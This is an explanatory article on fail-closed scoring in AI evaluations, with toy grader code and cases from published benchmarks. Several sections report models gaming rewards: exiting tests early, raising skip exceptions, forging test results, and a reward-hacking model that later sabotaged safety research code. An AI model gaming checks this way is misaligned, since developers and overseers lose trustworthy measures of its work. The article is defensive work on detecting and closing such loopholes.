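# Fail-closed evaluation: scoring default branches as failure and monitoring how often they are used

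## How an evaluation reaches a verdict, and what a default branch is

In an automated evaluation, one program gives an AI system a task, such as an arithmetic question or a bug to fix in a code repository, and another program scores the result by comparing it with what the task's author wanted. Developers use these scores to compare models and decide what to release. In reinforcement learning, a training method that shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever earns reward, the score can itself be the reward.

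The people who write a marking program cannot foresee everything that will reach it. The program may crash halfway, the answer may arrive in an unexpected format, time may run out, or the results file may not exist. The code still has to do something with the run. If it gives credit or quietly leaves the run out of the count, a system under pressure to score well can come to rely on these accidents. Fail-closed evaluation is a design approach in which a run passes only if a completed check shows that the system did the work.

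### One run, from set-up to average

Most of the vocabulary here follows Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial, or run. The transcript is the full record of what the system wrote and did. The outcome is the state the system leaves its environment in, which may not match what it wrote. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the system and collects its output. The grader is the part of the harness that turns output into a verdict or a score, and it is called a verifier when the score is used as a training reward.

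To test whether a coding agent can fix a bug, the harness starts a container (a sealed-off software environment), copies the repository into it and installs what the tests need. Any of these steps can fail before the agent starts work, and the harness must then stop the whole evaluation, retry the task or continue without it. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), stops at the first error unless the user sets a tolerance. It can also retry, but retries can bias the result. If an error affects only certain kinds of input, those inputs get more attempts than the rest, and so more chances to succeed.

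The agent then reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes or hits a limit. In Inspect, a limit on time or on the amount of text ends the run early without raising an error. The run still goes to the scorer, and UK AISI notes that such runs are nearly always scored as incorrect, so they usually count as zero in the average. If a run crashes instead and the evaluation continues, the run by default gets no score and is left out of the average, even if the agent got as far as one that hit a limit. A setting can send any partial work from the crashed run to the scorer.

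When the run ends, the harness collects the files the agent changed and the test suite's log. The log may be missing, or incomplete because the test process died. If the code only counts reported failures, an empty log gives the same result as a log in which every test passed. The harness therefore has to check that the tests ran before it treats the absence of failures as evidence of a pass.

The grader then parses the collected text to find the answer, for instance a number at the end of a paragraph. If it finds nothing, some graders try a second, looser parser. This is one kind of fallback, a substitute procedure for when the main one fails. If the second parser also finds nothing, the right response depends on whose output was unreadable. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts an answer that doesn't follow the required format as incorrect, because following the format was the evaluated model's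 job. When a second language model acts as the judge and its verdict is unreadable, Inspect records the run as unscored.

The check itself can also break. The comparison code may have a bug, the reference answer may be unusable, or the connection to the judge may drop. If the check raises an exception, Inspect records an error and produces no score.

The last step is to average over tasks. The code has to choose which runs to count in the denominator, and this choice can affect the result more than all the earlier steps. UK AISI gives an example with four runs: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict from the judge. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it excludes the last two runs. A harness that scored both as failures would report 0.25 for the same evidence, and one that gave both credit would report 0.75.

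### A grader with three default branches

The following toy grader marks questions whose answer is a whole number. It has the kind of faults a well-meaning programmer could introduce.

```python
def grade(run, expected):
    score = 1.0                   # assume correct, look for a mismatch
    if run.timed_out:
        return None               # the average skips None
    try:
        answer = parse_integer(run.output)  # None if no integer found
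        if answer is not None and answer != expected:
            score = 0.0
    except Exception:
        return 1.0                # "our bug, not the model's fault"
    return score
```

Suppose the question is 17 × 23, so that the expected answer is 391.

| What the system does | Path through the grader | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "391" | Parsed, no mismatch | 1.0 |
| Writes "390" | Parsed, mismatch | 0.0 |
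| Writes "I am not sure" | No integer found, initial value stands | 1.0 |
| Writes 5,000 nines in a row | Conversion to an integer raises an exception | 1.0 |
| Writes nothing until time runs out | Early return | None, run leaves the average |

(The fourth row works because current versions of Python by default refuse to convert a string of more than 4,300 digits.)

The last three rows go through default branches. A default branch is the path that grading code takes when no explicitly written case applies, for example a catch-all exception handler or an initial value that nothing overwrites. The timeout line counts as a default branch even though it has its own written condition, because that condition doesn't assess the work, and the result depends on how the averaging code handles an empty value. All three are also escape hatches, a broader term for any way a run can end without a completed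 check of the work, whether or not the designer intended it. An openly offered option to decline a task is also an escape hatch.

A system that can solve four of ten questions and answers all ten scores 0.4 here. If it stalls on the six it cannot solve, the average covers only the other four and is 1.0. Writing "I am not sure" on those six also gives 1.0, as does writing it on all ten without solving any. Stalling on all ten would leave nothing to average, and someone would probably notice the division by zero. The underlying fault is that the grader passes any answer it does not find to be wrong, without confirming that it is right.

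### What optimisation does to a rare branch

These branches hardly matter as long as systems reach them only by accident. If one run in a thousand crashes the grader and receives full marks, the average score rises by at most 0.001, far less than the noise in most evaluations. A programmer might reasonably leave the handler alone rather than spend an afternoon debugging it.

This reasoning fails when the system is trained on the score. Suppose that a policy (the trained rule that picks the system's actions) takes the crediting branch with probability 1/1000 and otherwise does honest work, which succeeds half the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each route's weight by its average score. The odds of taking the branch start at 1 to 999 and double every round. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even, and after twenty the policy takes the branch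 about 99.9% of the time. In general, the odds grow by a factor of 1/*p* per round, where *p* is the honest success rate. If *p* is 0.1, the odds are about even after only three rounds, so training favors the branch most strongly on the tasks that the system finds hardest.

Real training algorithms are messier than this. The policy's honest skill also improves, and training cannot reinforce a route that the policy never tries. But these details do not change the direction of the pressure. A developer who tries many models or prompts and keeps the top scorer has the same effect without any training.

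Reward hacking means getting a high score without accomplishing the intended task. NIST, the US standards institute, published a short account of it in late 2025. In training, models converge on unintended solutions that earn high rewards. In testing, the same loopholes mean that the evaluation no longer measures what evaluators think it measures, and comparisons become unfair to models that solve the task as intended. To judge whether a measurement is valid, NIST considers only whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, not what the model intended or understood. That rule is useful for default branches because a run can end up in one by strategy or by bad luck, and the recorded score is equally wrong in both cases.

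The effect is much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs by keeping and varying the ones that score best. In one account, a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unbounded board as its final project. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding happened to let it choose squares enormously far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games because their opponents expanded their internal representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

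The forfeit rule, which looks sensible and even strict, gave a crashed program a loss. In a two-player game that also gives the opponent a win, so the rule rewarded any program that caused its opponent to crash, without checking for five in a row. The same thing can happen in any evaluation where the system under test can break the part that judges it.

Lehman and colleagues report a more direct case from GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolution. Its fitness score rewarded programs whose output came close to target output stored in text files. Some programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the target files, and because there was nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. In another experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and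 GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The organisers picked these cases from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the anecdotes show that selection can find such branches but are weak evidence of how often it does. Current benchmarks have the problem too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built working exploits for all ten agent benchmarks they audited.

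### Fail-closed and fail-open

The same design choice arises in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for mechanisms that control who may use stored information. One of them, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A mechanism that follows this principle denies access unless a listed condition allows it, whereas the opposite design grants access unless a listed condition forbids it.

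They give two arguments. The first is that the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of its objects, and denying access to those by default is safer. The second is that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission is more likely to be noticed, because it tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains. A bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, and ordinary use may never reveal it.

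MITRE now lists violations of this principle as *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", in its public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. The entry covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", keeping things running and support costs low, and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the intended connection. When the switch's address table overflows, it may start to broadcast all traffic to every connection. An attacker who wants to eavesdrop can flood the table, much as the tic-tac-toe network overran its opponents' memory.

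An evaluation grants or withholds credit rather than access. A fail-closed evaluation accepts a claim only on positive evidence from a completed check, and never counts errors or gaps in the claim's favour. A fail-open evaluation accepts the claim when something breaks. The toy grader is fail-open because its first line gives full marks and the later lines only check for reasons to withdraw them.

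The argument about which mistakes get noticed applies only partly to evaluations. A locked-out user complains, but a correct answer that scored zero looks like any other wrong answer in the results. Developers do notice when a grader rejects every correct answer. Anthropic advises that if a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken. A grader that rejects one correct answer in twenty doesn't produce this pattern.

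Whether a default is fail-closed depends on the claim that the score is meant to support. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, points out that treating denied access as safe tacitly assumes that people want the system for its information. When software controls a physical object, refusing access can be dangerous. He cites the Ethiopian Airlines pilots who tried and failed to override their aircraft's stall-control software in March 2019. Scoring default branches as failure similarly assumes that an evaluation needs to guard against a false pass. That is true for a leaderboard or a training reward, but not when evaluators test whether a model can carry out, say, a cyberattack. In that case failure is the reassuring result, and a crashed run scored as zero counts towards the conclusion that the model is harmless.

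When the claim is the usual one, that the system did the task, a default branch can produce two errors. A false pass is a run scored as success although the system did not do the task, and a false negative is a run scored as failure although it did. Let *q* be the share of runs that reach a default branch, and *a* the share of those runs in which the work was correct. Giving credit in the branch produces false passes in *q*(1 − *a*) of all runs, and scoring these runs as failures produces false negatives in *qa*. If 2% of runs crash the grader and the work is correct in 90% of those, giving credit mis-scores 0.2% of all runs, while scoring them as failures mis-scores 1.8%. Giving credit is more accurate in this example, which is the argument for leniency.

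Both *q* and *a* change once a policy is optimised against the score. If the default branch gives a reward, *q* rises and *a* falls, because the branch doesn't require the work to be done. If it gives no reward, the policy gains by avoiding it, and *q* shrinks wherever the policy has any control. For example, a model that used to write "three hundred and ninety-one" learns to write 391. The policy can't control whether a container starts, so false negatives from failed starts remain however long training continues.

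## Where scoring code has given credit by default

Every fault in the toy grader has a counterpart in a published benchmark or a real training environment. Auditors found some of these cases by reading the grading code and building an attack to prove that it would earn credit. Such an attack shows that credit is available, but not that any model has received it. In other cases, a model found the default branch during training, and in one, a model stopped working and received full marks.

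### A clean exit taken as a pass

When a program ends, it passes the operating system a number called its exit status, and by convention zero means that it finished normally. Test runners follow this convention by exiting with zero if no test failed and with another number if one did. A harness that checks only the exit status therefore assumes that only a successful test run can produce a zero. This assumption is weak because the code under test often runs in the same process as the tests. If that code exits early with status zero, the harness receives the same status as after a successful run, although the tests never finished.

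*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reasoning model that was being trained to program, with its reward decided by unit tests (small programs that each check one behaviour of the code). The model learned to exit before all the tests had run, and the harness rewarded it as if it had passed. It also learned to raise the exception that testing tools use to mark a test as skipped. Testing tools do not count a skip as a failure because programmers skip tests for good reasons, for instance when a test only makes sense on Windows and the machine runs Linux. The reward code, however, treated the absence of failures as success. Both methods worked across the training environments, so the model could reuse them on different tasks.

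In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic later gave a model information about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, including the early exit, which ends the test process with status zero. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable, and the model learned to cheat and was rewarded for it. Because the researchers supplied the idea, the experiment is poor evidence that a model would find the exit unaided. But it does show that the damage can go beyond a wrong score, because as the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests, including one in which it sabotaged code for safety research.

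### Credit for an empty answer

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test replies and makes changes in a company database. The grader compares the final database with the one that the task's author expected, and for some tasks it also looks for particular facts in the agent's messages. Some customers ask for things that company policy forbids, such as a refund on a ticket that does not allow one. The correct final database is then the unchanged one, and an agent that does nothing leaves it unchanged.

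In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a null agent, a dummy system that returns empty responses, on τ-bench's airline tasks, and it scored 38%. It passed tasks where the database should not change. The grader correctly found no change, but it did not check whether the agent had understood the request or told the customer anything. An agent that scores 45% on these tasks is therefore only seven points ahead of the null agent, though its score suggests that it can handle almost half of them. If a developer used the same score as a training reward, an agent that returned only empty responses would earn full reward on more than a third of the tasks.

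The sorting program in the previous section that returned an empty list passed for a similar reason. A condition about every item in a collection is true when the collection is empty. Wang and colleagues report the same error in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Its grader marks a task as solved if every test result it reads from the log is a pass, so a task with no results in its log also counts as solved. Their attack didn't need an empty log, because it produced fake test results.

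A simpler coding error gave more undeserved credit in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long, realistic tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to summarise a book chapter. The model read the chapter and stopped without writing a summary. The harness correctly marked the submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score, because the scoring code did not depend on the result of the validity check.

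Shao and colleagues measure such errors with the "Mislead gap", the score obtained through a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They could calculate the gap for five cases, and it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest gap came from the empty summary, whose score fell from full marks to zero once a submission had to be valid to earn credit. They found no sign of a strategy in that run and recorded the model's engagement with the flaw as "none". Although the model appears not to have exploited the flaw intentionally, the measurement is still invalid under NIST's rule, which applies whatever the model intended.

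### A validator that never reads the answer

Unlike the WildClawBench harness, which examined the submission, the validation function in FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of practical tasks from real workplaces, did not look at the answer. In the lines Wang and colleagues reproduce, the function checks whether the last message in the conversation came from the assistant and, if it did, returns a score of 1.0. It never compares the text with the expected answer, so any final message from the agent earns full marks, even gibberish.

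The condition excludes almost nothing, because an agent that has finished its work will normally have written the last message. The function returns full marks with the status text "Recieved answer" [sic], which accurately describes what the code has established. The fault is hard to notice from the benchmark's results alone, because every agent that replies gets the same high score, which could also mean that the tasks are easy.

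Wang and colleagues cite FieldWorkArena in the instructions for BenchJack, their automated auditing system, as an example of a benchmark whose validator checks a message's role or format but not its content. It was not among the ten benchmarks they audited. Their checklist for benchmark authors also includes checking that the scoring code calls the validation functions it imports, since a benchmark can contain a good comparison function and never use it.

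### A grader error turned into a missing score

MLE-bench gives agents 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. It scores each submission with the competition's own metric and compares the score with the human leaderboard to decide whether the submission would have won a gold, silver or bronze medal.

According to Wang and colleagues, a single wrapper around every competition's metric catches any exception and returns None, Python's empty value, as the score. They write that later code does not treat None as a failure, and that the log records the run as "non-failing". An agent could therefore avoid a failure in any of the benchmark's competitions by submitting a correctly formatted file with values the metric cannot handle.

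MLE-bench's own code contradicts the most important part of this account. The function that awards medals, `rank_score()`, explicitly handles a missing score by returning "false" for gold, silver and bronze, and for whether the submission beat the median competitor. The *MLE-bench* repository recommends reporting the percentage of attempts that win any medal, averaged over at least three repetitions. A submission that crashes the metric therefore cannot win a medal or raise the percentage that people compare. Some other record may still describe the run as non-failing, but that would not give it credit on a leaderboard.

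Wang and colleagues' result on MLE-bench doesn't support their claim about the exception handler either. Their attack scored perfectly on 74 of the 75 competitions by reconstructing the hidden answers from public Kaggle data, without using the handler.

The handler does hide the cause of the zero. If a metric has a bug and crashes on a good submission, the agent loses a medal it deserved, and the medal result looks the same as for a useless submission. The handler can therefore cause false negatives, the opposite of the danger the audit describes.

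The medal function also shows why returning a low number isn't enough to make a handler safe. In some competitions the score measures error, so lower is better, and the function awards gold to any score at or below the gold threshold. If the handler returned zero, a crash would win gold in every such competition with a threshold above zero. Returning None is safe here only because the next function has an explicit case for it.

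### Failures that leave the count

A harness can also raise a score without giving failed runs any credit, by leaving them out of the average, as the toy grader did with timeouts. This has the same effect as giving each dropped run the average score of the remaining runs, so an agent that scores higher on the tasks it finishes gains more from each dropped run.

Inspect's default treatment of crashed runs, described in the previous section, works this way, although UK AISI documents it and users can change it. The same thing can happen less visibly within a single task. SkillsBench is a benchmark of 88 tasks that runs its checks with pytest, a common Python testing tool. In about 13 of those tasks, Wang and colleagues found tests that were skipped when the agent's output was missing. Pytest does not count a skip as a failure, so an agent that produced no file could avoid the test that would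 have caught the omission. The programmer may have reasoned that there was nothing to test without a file, which would be sensible during development, when a missing file often means that someone has not built that part yet, but in an evaluation it means the agent has failed.

### A guess in place of an answer

MMLU-Pro is a large multiple-choice test whose questions mostly have ten options. When its scoring script cannot extract a letter from the model's text, it picks an option at random and gives a full mark if the pick is correct. A model that returned only blank responses would score about 10%.

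There is a reasonable argument for guessing at random when an answer cannot be read. The guesses are right about 10% of the time, so a model that never gives a readable answer scores about the same as one that picks letters at random. If 5% of a model's answers are unreadable, the guesses add about half a percentage point to its score. Training would not push a model toward this branch either, as long as the model had some idea of the answer, because its own best guess would score higher on average. The drawback is that the accuracy figure mixes the model's answers with the script's guesses.

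The looser parsers that run before the guess are harder to defend. The script first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" and a letter. If both fail, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the text. That letter can be the pronoun "I", so if a model writes "I cannot tell", the script records option I as its answer and gives full credit whenever option I is correct.

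SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing tasks, has a fallback of the same kind for test logs. Its grader normally reads the test results between two marker lines. Wang and colleagues report that if it finds no results there, it searches the entire log. The log can contain text that the agent's own code printed, so the fallback accepts weaker evidence than the main parser when something has already gone wrong. Inspect's extraction scorers, by contrast, do not try to recover a badly formatted answer. UK AISI notes that the score includes a reason, so readers can tell such an answer from a wrong one.

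### Logic gaps and forged evidence

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws they looked for into eight classes, which they derived from earlier reports of reward hacking.

| Class | Flaw | Example from Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's patch and the tests in the same container |
| V2 | The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
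| V3 | The grader executes text that the agent controls | AgentBench runs part of an agent's answer as Python code |
| V4 | The agent can give instructions to a language-model judge | WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to separate the two |
| V5 | String matching is too weak | WebArena accepts some answers that merely contain the expected text, so a long list of numbers satisfies many tasks |
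| V6 | The evaluation logic has gaps | FieldWorkArena checks who wrote the last message and ignores what it says |
| V7 | The grader trusts output that the agent can alter | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file in a folder that the agent can write to |
| V8 | The agent has more permissions than it needs | An AgentBench component runs with control over the host machine's containers |

Most cases in this section belong to V6, evaluation logic gaps. BenchJack's instructions describe this class as scoring code with paths that skip checks, award points without verification or contain bugs, and they list error handling that defaults to a pass as a warning sign. An agent can benefit from such a gap without faking anything. The empty summary in WildClawBench was not disguised, and the harness detected that it was invalid.

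With forged evidence, which falls mainly under V7, the check runs to the end and reads the right file, but the agent has written the file's contents. A short configuration file in an agent's patch was enough to make SWE-bench Verified record every test as a pass, whether or not the bug was still there. Scoring default branches as failure does not prevent this, because the run never reaches a default branch. The remedy is to run the grader where the agent cannot tamper with it.

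The two can also combine. In FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming tasks, the agent and the verifier work one after the other in the same sandbox, so the agent can write a winning score into the results file before the verifier starts. The verifier replaces that score with its own if it finishes, but if it crashes early, the agent's score stays in place and the harness accepts it by default. The early exits at OpenAI and Anthropic also combine the two, since the harness did not confirm that the tests had run and relied on a status number from a process that the model's code could end.

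BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks, mostly in V2, V3, V6 and V7. The many evaluation logic gaps were usually tied to particular tasks, and an attacker had to work out how to exploit each one. Isolation flaws were fewer but did far more damage, because a single one could expose every task in a benchmark. Wang and colleagues built attacks that reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task, most often by exploiting V1 and V7 flaws. Their summary of each benchmark's main flaw lists V6 only for MLE-bench, where the successful attack did not use it.

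These counts are approximate. BenchJack is a coding agent that reads code and lists what looks wrong, and it records these flaws as detected but not yet verified. Wang and colleagues then confirmed one working attack per benchmark, which is much stronger evidence than a listed flaw. A listed flaw can be less serious than its description, as with the MLE-bench handler. The boundaries between classes are also unclear. Wang and colleagues put the SWE-bench Verified attack under V7 in one place, V1 in another, and both V6 and V7 in a third.

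Wang and colleagues wrote fixes for all ten benchmarks but describe them collectively as "merged or proposed", so it is unclear which have been merged. In their revised MLE-bench, the handler catches only the exception that signals an invalid submission, and other grader errors become visible. In their revised SkillsBench, tests that used to be skipped when output was missing now fail. Shao and colleagues corrected the WildClawBench score by rescoring the run, but they may not have fixed the harness that produced it. Anyone who relies on one of these benchmarks needs to check which version they are running, and older published scores may still come from the faulty code.

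### How often models take the credit

Audits of existing code give little evidence of how often models benefit from default credit in practice. Shao and colleagues provide more, because they examined the records of 2,385 past runs across 15 benchmarks. In the audits that covered every record, they found 352 runs whose scores overstated the model's ability. In 303 of these, the model had found the answer in a public source or the task had revealed it. Only six involved a flaw in the evaluation pipeline, a category that includes invalid submissions that received full marks and timing tests that a model can beat by storing earlier results.

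The count of six is probably too low. Shao and colleagues used a language model to judge the records, and it missed 9 of the 38 cases of copying from a source that humans had labeled on one benchmark. They rate pipeline flaws as harder to detect than copying, because the submitted work often looks ordinary. The count also excludes the WildClawBench case, because it came from 105 runs they had picked out as suspicious. Even so, the figures suggest that ordinary test runs end in a faulty scoring path much less often than in a copied answer.

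Models do not take every such opportunity. In AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, Shao and colleagues found evaluation-pipeline flaws in 11. One task timed a sorting program five times on identical data, so a program could have saved its first result and returned it in the later trials. The agent wrote a genuine sorting program instead. This should not much reassure a developer who plans to use the same scoring code as a reward. Baker and colleagues monitored a model whose reward depended on the tests, and it found two ways to earn the reward without passing them.

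## Scoring every default branch as failure

Fail-closed scoring gives a run credit only if a completed check produced positive evidence of success. A log with no failures is not enough, and neither is a zero exit status, which is how the early exits at OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit.

The rule only determines credit, so a harness can still record a crashed grader and a wrong answer under different labels, as long as neither counts as a pass.

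### Building the rule into a grader

The simplest change is to start the score at zero and raise it in one place. The toy grader started at 1.0, so every case its author forgot received full marks. Starting at zero gives those cases no credit. It also makes the code easier to review, because a reader can find the lines that raise the score and check what must happen before each one runs.

The grader should check that a submission has the required form before scoring it, and the score must depend on the result of that check, unlike in WildClawBench. Wang and colleagues did this when they repaired SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 long programming tasks. Their harness first tests whether the agent's patch applies cleanly to the repository and stops with a dedicated error code if it doesn't. It runs the task's set-up command before applying the patch and adds the test files afterwards, so the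 patch cannot interfere with the set-up or replace the tests.

If the check is a test suite, the test process should send an explicit success signal after the last test, and the harness should score any exit without that signal as a failure. A program that quits halfway with status zero then fails. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, used such a harness to repeat an evaluation on 421 Python problems. The harness also stores the function that writes the result before it runs the generated code, so that the code cannot easily substitute its own version. An early scorer from the same project shows why the signal is useful. It could define the function containing a problem's tests without calling it, and so it recorded passes for untested code.

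The harness also has to know which tests should have run. A short function can combine this with the success signal:

```python
def grade_tests(report, expected_names):
    if report is None or not report.finished:   # no success signal
        return 0.0
    if not expected_names:                      # nothing to check against
        return 0.0
    for name in expected_names:
        if report.results.get(name) != "passed":
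            return 0.0                          # failed, skipped or missing
    return 1.0
```

The loop goes through the tests that should exist, whereas Terminal-Bench's original grader went through only the results it found. An empty log therefore fails at the first expected test. Comparing only the number of tests run with the number expected would also catch an empty log, but an agent could replace a hard test with a trivial one without changing the total. In their repaired SWE-bench Pro, Wang and colleagues also reject a run if any expected test appears as failed anywhere in the log, which catches a forged pass that follows a real failure.

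A missing result must also count as a failure. Some tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents on desktop computing, have several alternative checks, and OSWorld takes the best result. The original code silently dropped a check if a file it needed was missing, and the repaired code scores that check as zero. Stored results need checking too. SWE-bench Verified skipped the evaluation if it found a finished report on disk, so anyone who could place a report there could choose the verdict. The repaired version accepts a stored report only if it carries a fingerprint computed from the patch, the task and the software environment, which ties the report to the submission being tested.

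An exception handler may return a failure or pass the exception on and let the evaluation stop, but it may not return a passing value.

What counts as failure is less obvious when the score is continuous. One example is *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that analyse particle-physics data. The harness freezes each program and runs it on simulated datasets whose true values the agent has never seen. It then computes a penalty Δ, which grows with the error and with the uncertainty that the program reports, and converts it into a score of e^(−2Δ). If the program crashes or returns nothing usable, the harness calculates the penalty as if the program had reported the middle of the allowed range, with the whole spread of allowed values as its uncertainty.

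For the mass of the Higgs boson, this penalty is about 4.5, which alone would reduce the score to roughly 0.01%. A program that very confidently reports a badly wrong value can lose even more. But a program can never gain by crashing instead of reporting an uninformed answer, because a crash is penalised at least as heavily. The method works for any score where the benchmark's author can say what an uninformed answer should score.

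### The toy grader, corrected

Applied to the toy grader, the rule gives this:

```python
def grade(run, expected):
    score = 0.0                        # no credit until a check succeeds
    try:
        if not run.timed_out:
            answer = parse_integer(run.output)  # None if no integer found
            if type(answer) is int and answer == expected:
                score = 1.0            # the only line that gives credit
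    except Exception as error:
        score = 0.0
        record_grader_error(run, error)
    return score
```

The answer "I am not sure" contains no integer, so the parser returns None, the comparison never runs and the score stays at zero. The answer of 5,000 nines still raises an exception, but the handler now returns zero and records a grader problem. A run that times out also gets a zero, and because zero is a number, the run stays in the average.

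The system that can solve four questions out of ten now scores 0.4 whether it guesses wrongly on the other six, stalls on them or writes that it is not sure. If it writes "I am not sure" on all ten, it scores 0.

Two seemingly redundant details prevent undeserved credit. The handler sets the score to zero even though nothing after the comparison can currently fail. If someone later adds a step there and it crashes, the check will not have finished, and the run should not keep its credit. The type test protects against a missing answer key. Without it, a question whose expected answer was None would give full marks to every response without a number, because None equals None.

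### Testing the grader

A grader is a program, and its author can test it by submitting work whose correct score is already known.

In item L3 of their checklist for benchmark authors, Wang and colleagues say to run a null agent, which submits an empty response, on every task and to treat any score above zero as a flaw in the evaluation logic. Each task has to be checked because an average can hide the problem. A null agent that passes 2% of a benchmark looks harmless, but it gets full marks on those tasks. Where the right outcome is to change nothing, as in some τ-bench tasks, the benchmark author needs further evidence that only a working agent would leave, such as a message telling the customer why a refund is impossible.

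Deliberately wrong submissions test more of the code than a null agent does, since a null agent may never get past the first validation step. Fetanat tried programs that returned nothing, programs that exited cleanly and programs that forged the success signal, and the harness rejected all of them. It also accepted the reference solutions to all 421 problems. This second test is necessary because a grader that always returned zero would also reject every wrong program.

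Impossible submissions are useful for testing graders that are too opaque to review line by line, such as a language model acting as judge. Fetanat took 13,404 answers from a Qwen model and inserted an extra bracket into each, so that none of them could run. A larger Qwen model, which judged code by reading it, accepted 84.1% of the answers before the change and 60.2% afterwards. The judge therefore does not reliably check whether code is valid, which we can tell without knowing how it reaches its verdicts.

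The remaining default branches are ones that no ordinary submission reaches, so the tester has to cause the fault. For a coding benchmark, this means killing the test process after half the tests, deleting the results file, making the comparison function raise an exception, cutting the connection to the judge and removing the answer key. In each case the submission should be a correct one. If a wrong submission gets a zero, the grader may have noticed the fault or simply marked the work, whereas a correct submission that gets full marks after its results file has gone shows that the grader gave credit without evidence. For the toy grader, such tests take a few lines:

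```python
assert grade(CORRECT, 391) == 1.0
for run in [EMPTY, UNSURE, NINES, TIMED_OUT]:
    assert grade(run, 391) == 0.0
assert grade(UNSURE, None) == 0.0      # answer key missing
with parser_that_crashes():
    assert grade(CORRECT, 391) == 0.0
```

Novák and colleagues went further than most by building nine flawed submissions and ten hostile programs. The hostile programs mainly test the harness's isolation. For example, they try to read the hidden true values, open a network connection, write outside their own folder, use up the memory or return malformed results. Most of the flawed submissions are the expert reference analysis with one change, so the effect of each fault is easy to see.

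On the Higgs-mass task, a program that crashed on more than half of the datasets received 1% of the reference score, and programs that reported a memorised value or a constant received less than 1%. A submission that understated its uncertainties received 34%. Milder faults lowered the score much less, to 88% for overstating every uncertainty threefold and 76% for ignoring part of the data.

In a task on calibrating the detector for electrons and muons, a submission with fabricated probes (the particles used to measure how often the detector recognises an electron or muon) reached 69% of the reference score. Every other flawed submission stayed below 27%, and one that crashed scored zero. The fabricated submission probably scored so high because the score averages over four groups of corrections, so a submission that gets one group completely wrong can keep up to three quarters of the credit.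 According to Novák and colleagues, the submission relabelled a fifth of the failing probes as passing, and only the corrections it manipulated were far from the truth. Most of the 69% was therefore credit for sound work. Still, a system trained on this score would do much better by fabricating data than by crashing. To prevent that, a benchmark author has to give zero to any submission that shows evidence of fabrication.

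### Credit that strict graders withhold

Fetanat compared three versions of a small Qwen model, the original and two with further training, and generated 128 answers per problem with each. For unknown reasons, the two trained versions produced mostly broken code, typically with an extra bracket. Across all three versions, Python could not parse 70,239 answers, and the harness credited none of them. As Fetanat acknowledges, this is a weak test of the rule, because code that cannot be parsed cannot run, and the project's older scorer credited none of these answers either. A more informative comparison is with the language-model judge, whose approval rates for the three versions imply that it accepted about 60% of the same answers.

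The new harness also produced higher pass rates than the older scorer, by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points depending on the model and the number of attempts allowed, even though it has extra safeguards against false passes. The older scorer could not process the tests for eleven problems and by design gave every answer to them zero, so no model could pass them. Scoring an unfinished check as a failure prevents false passes, but it also rejects correct answers, so finishing the check is better. For the original model with 128 attempts per problem, the difference of 2.61 points is exactly eleven problems out of 421, which suggests that the model could solve all eleven.

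Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, ran a permissive grader and a strict one on the same submissions to measure how much undeserved credit the permissive one gives. The permissive grader puts the agent's files in a folder with the tests, runs pytest and accepts a reported pass. An agent can get a false pass by exiting early, returning an object that compares as equal to everything, or adding a configuration file that rewrites the test results. The strict grader loads the solution in a separate process, calls the required function on the same inputs and compares each returned value with the expected one as text. An early exit counts as a failure because it returns no value, the object's equality method has no effect on a text comparison, and the configuration file never loads because the strict grader doesn't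 use pytest.

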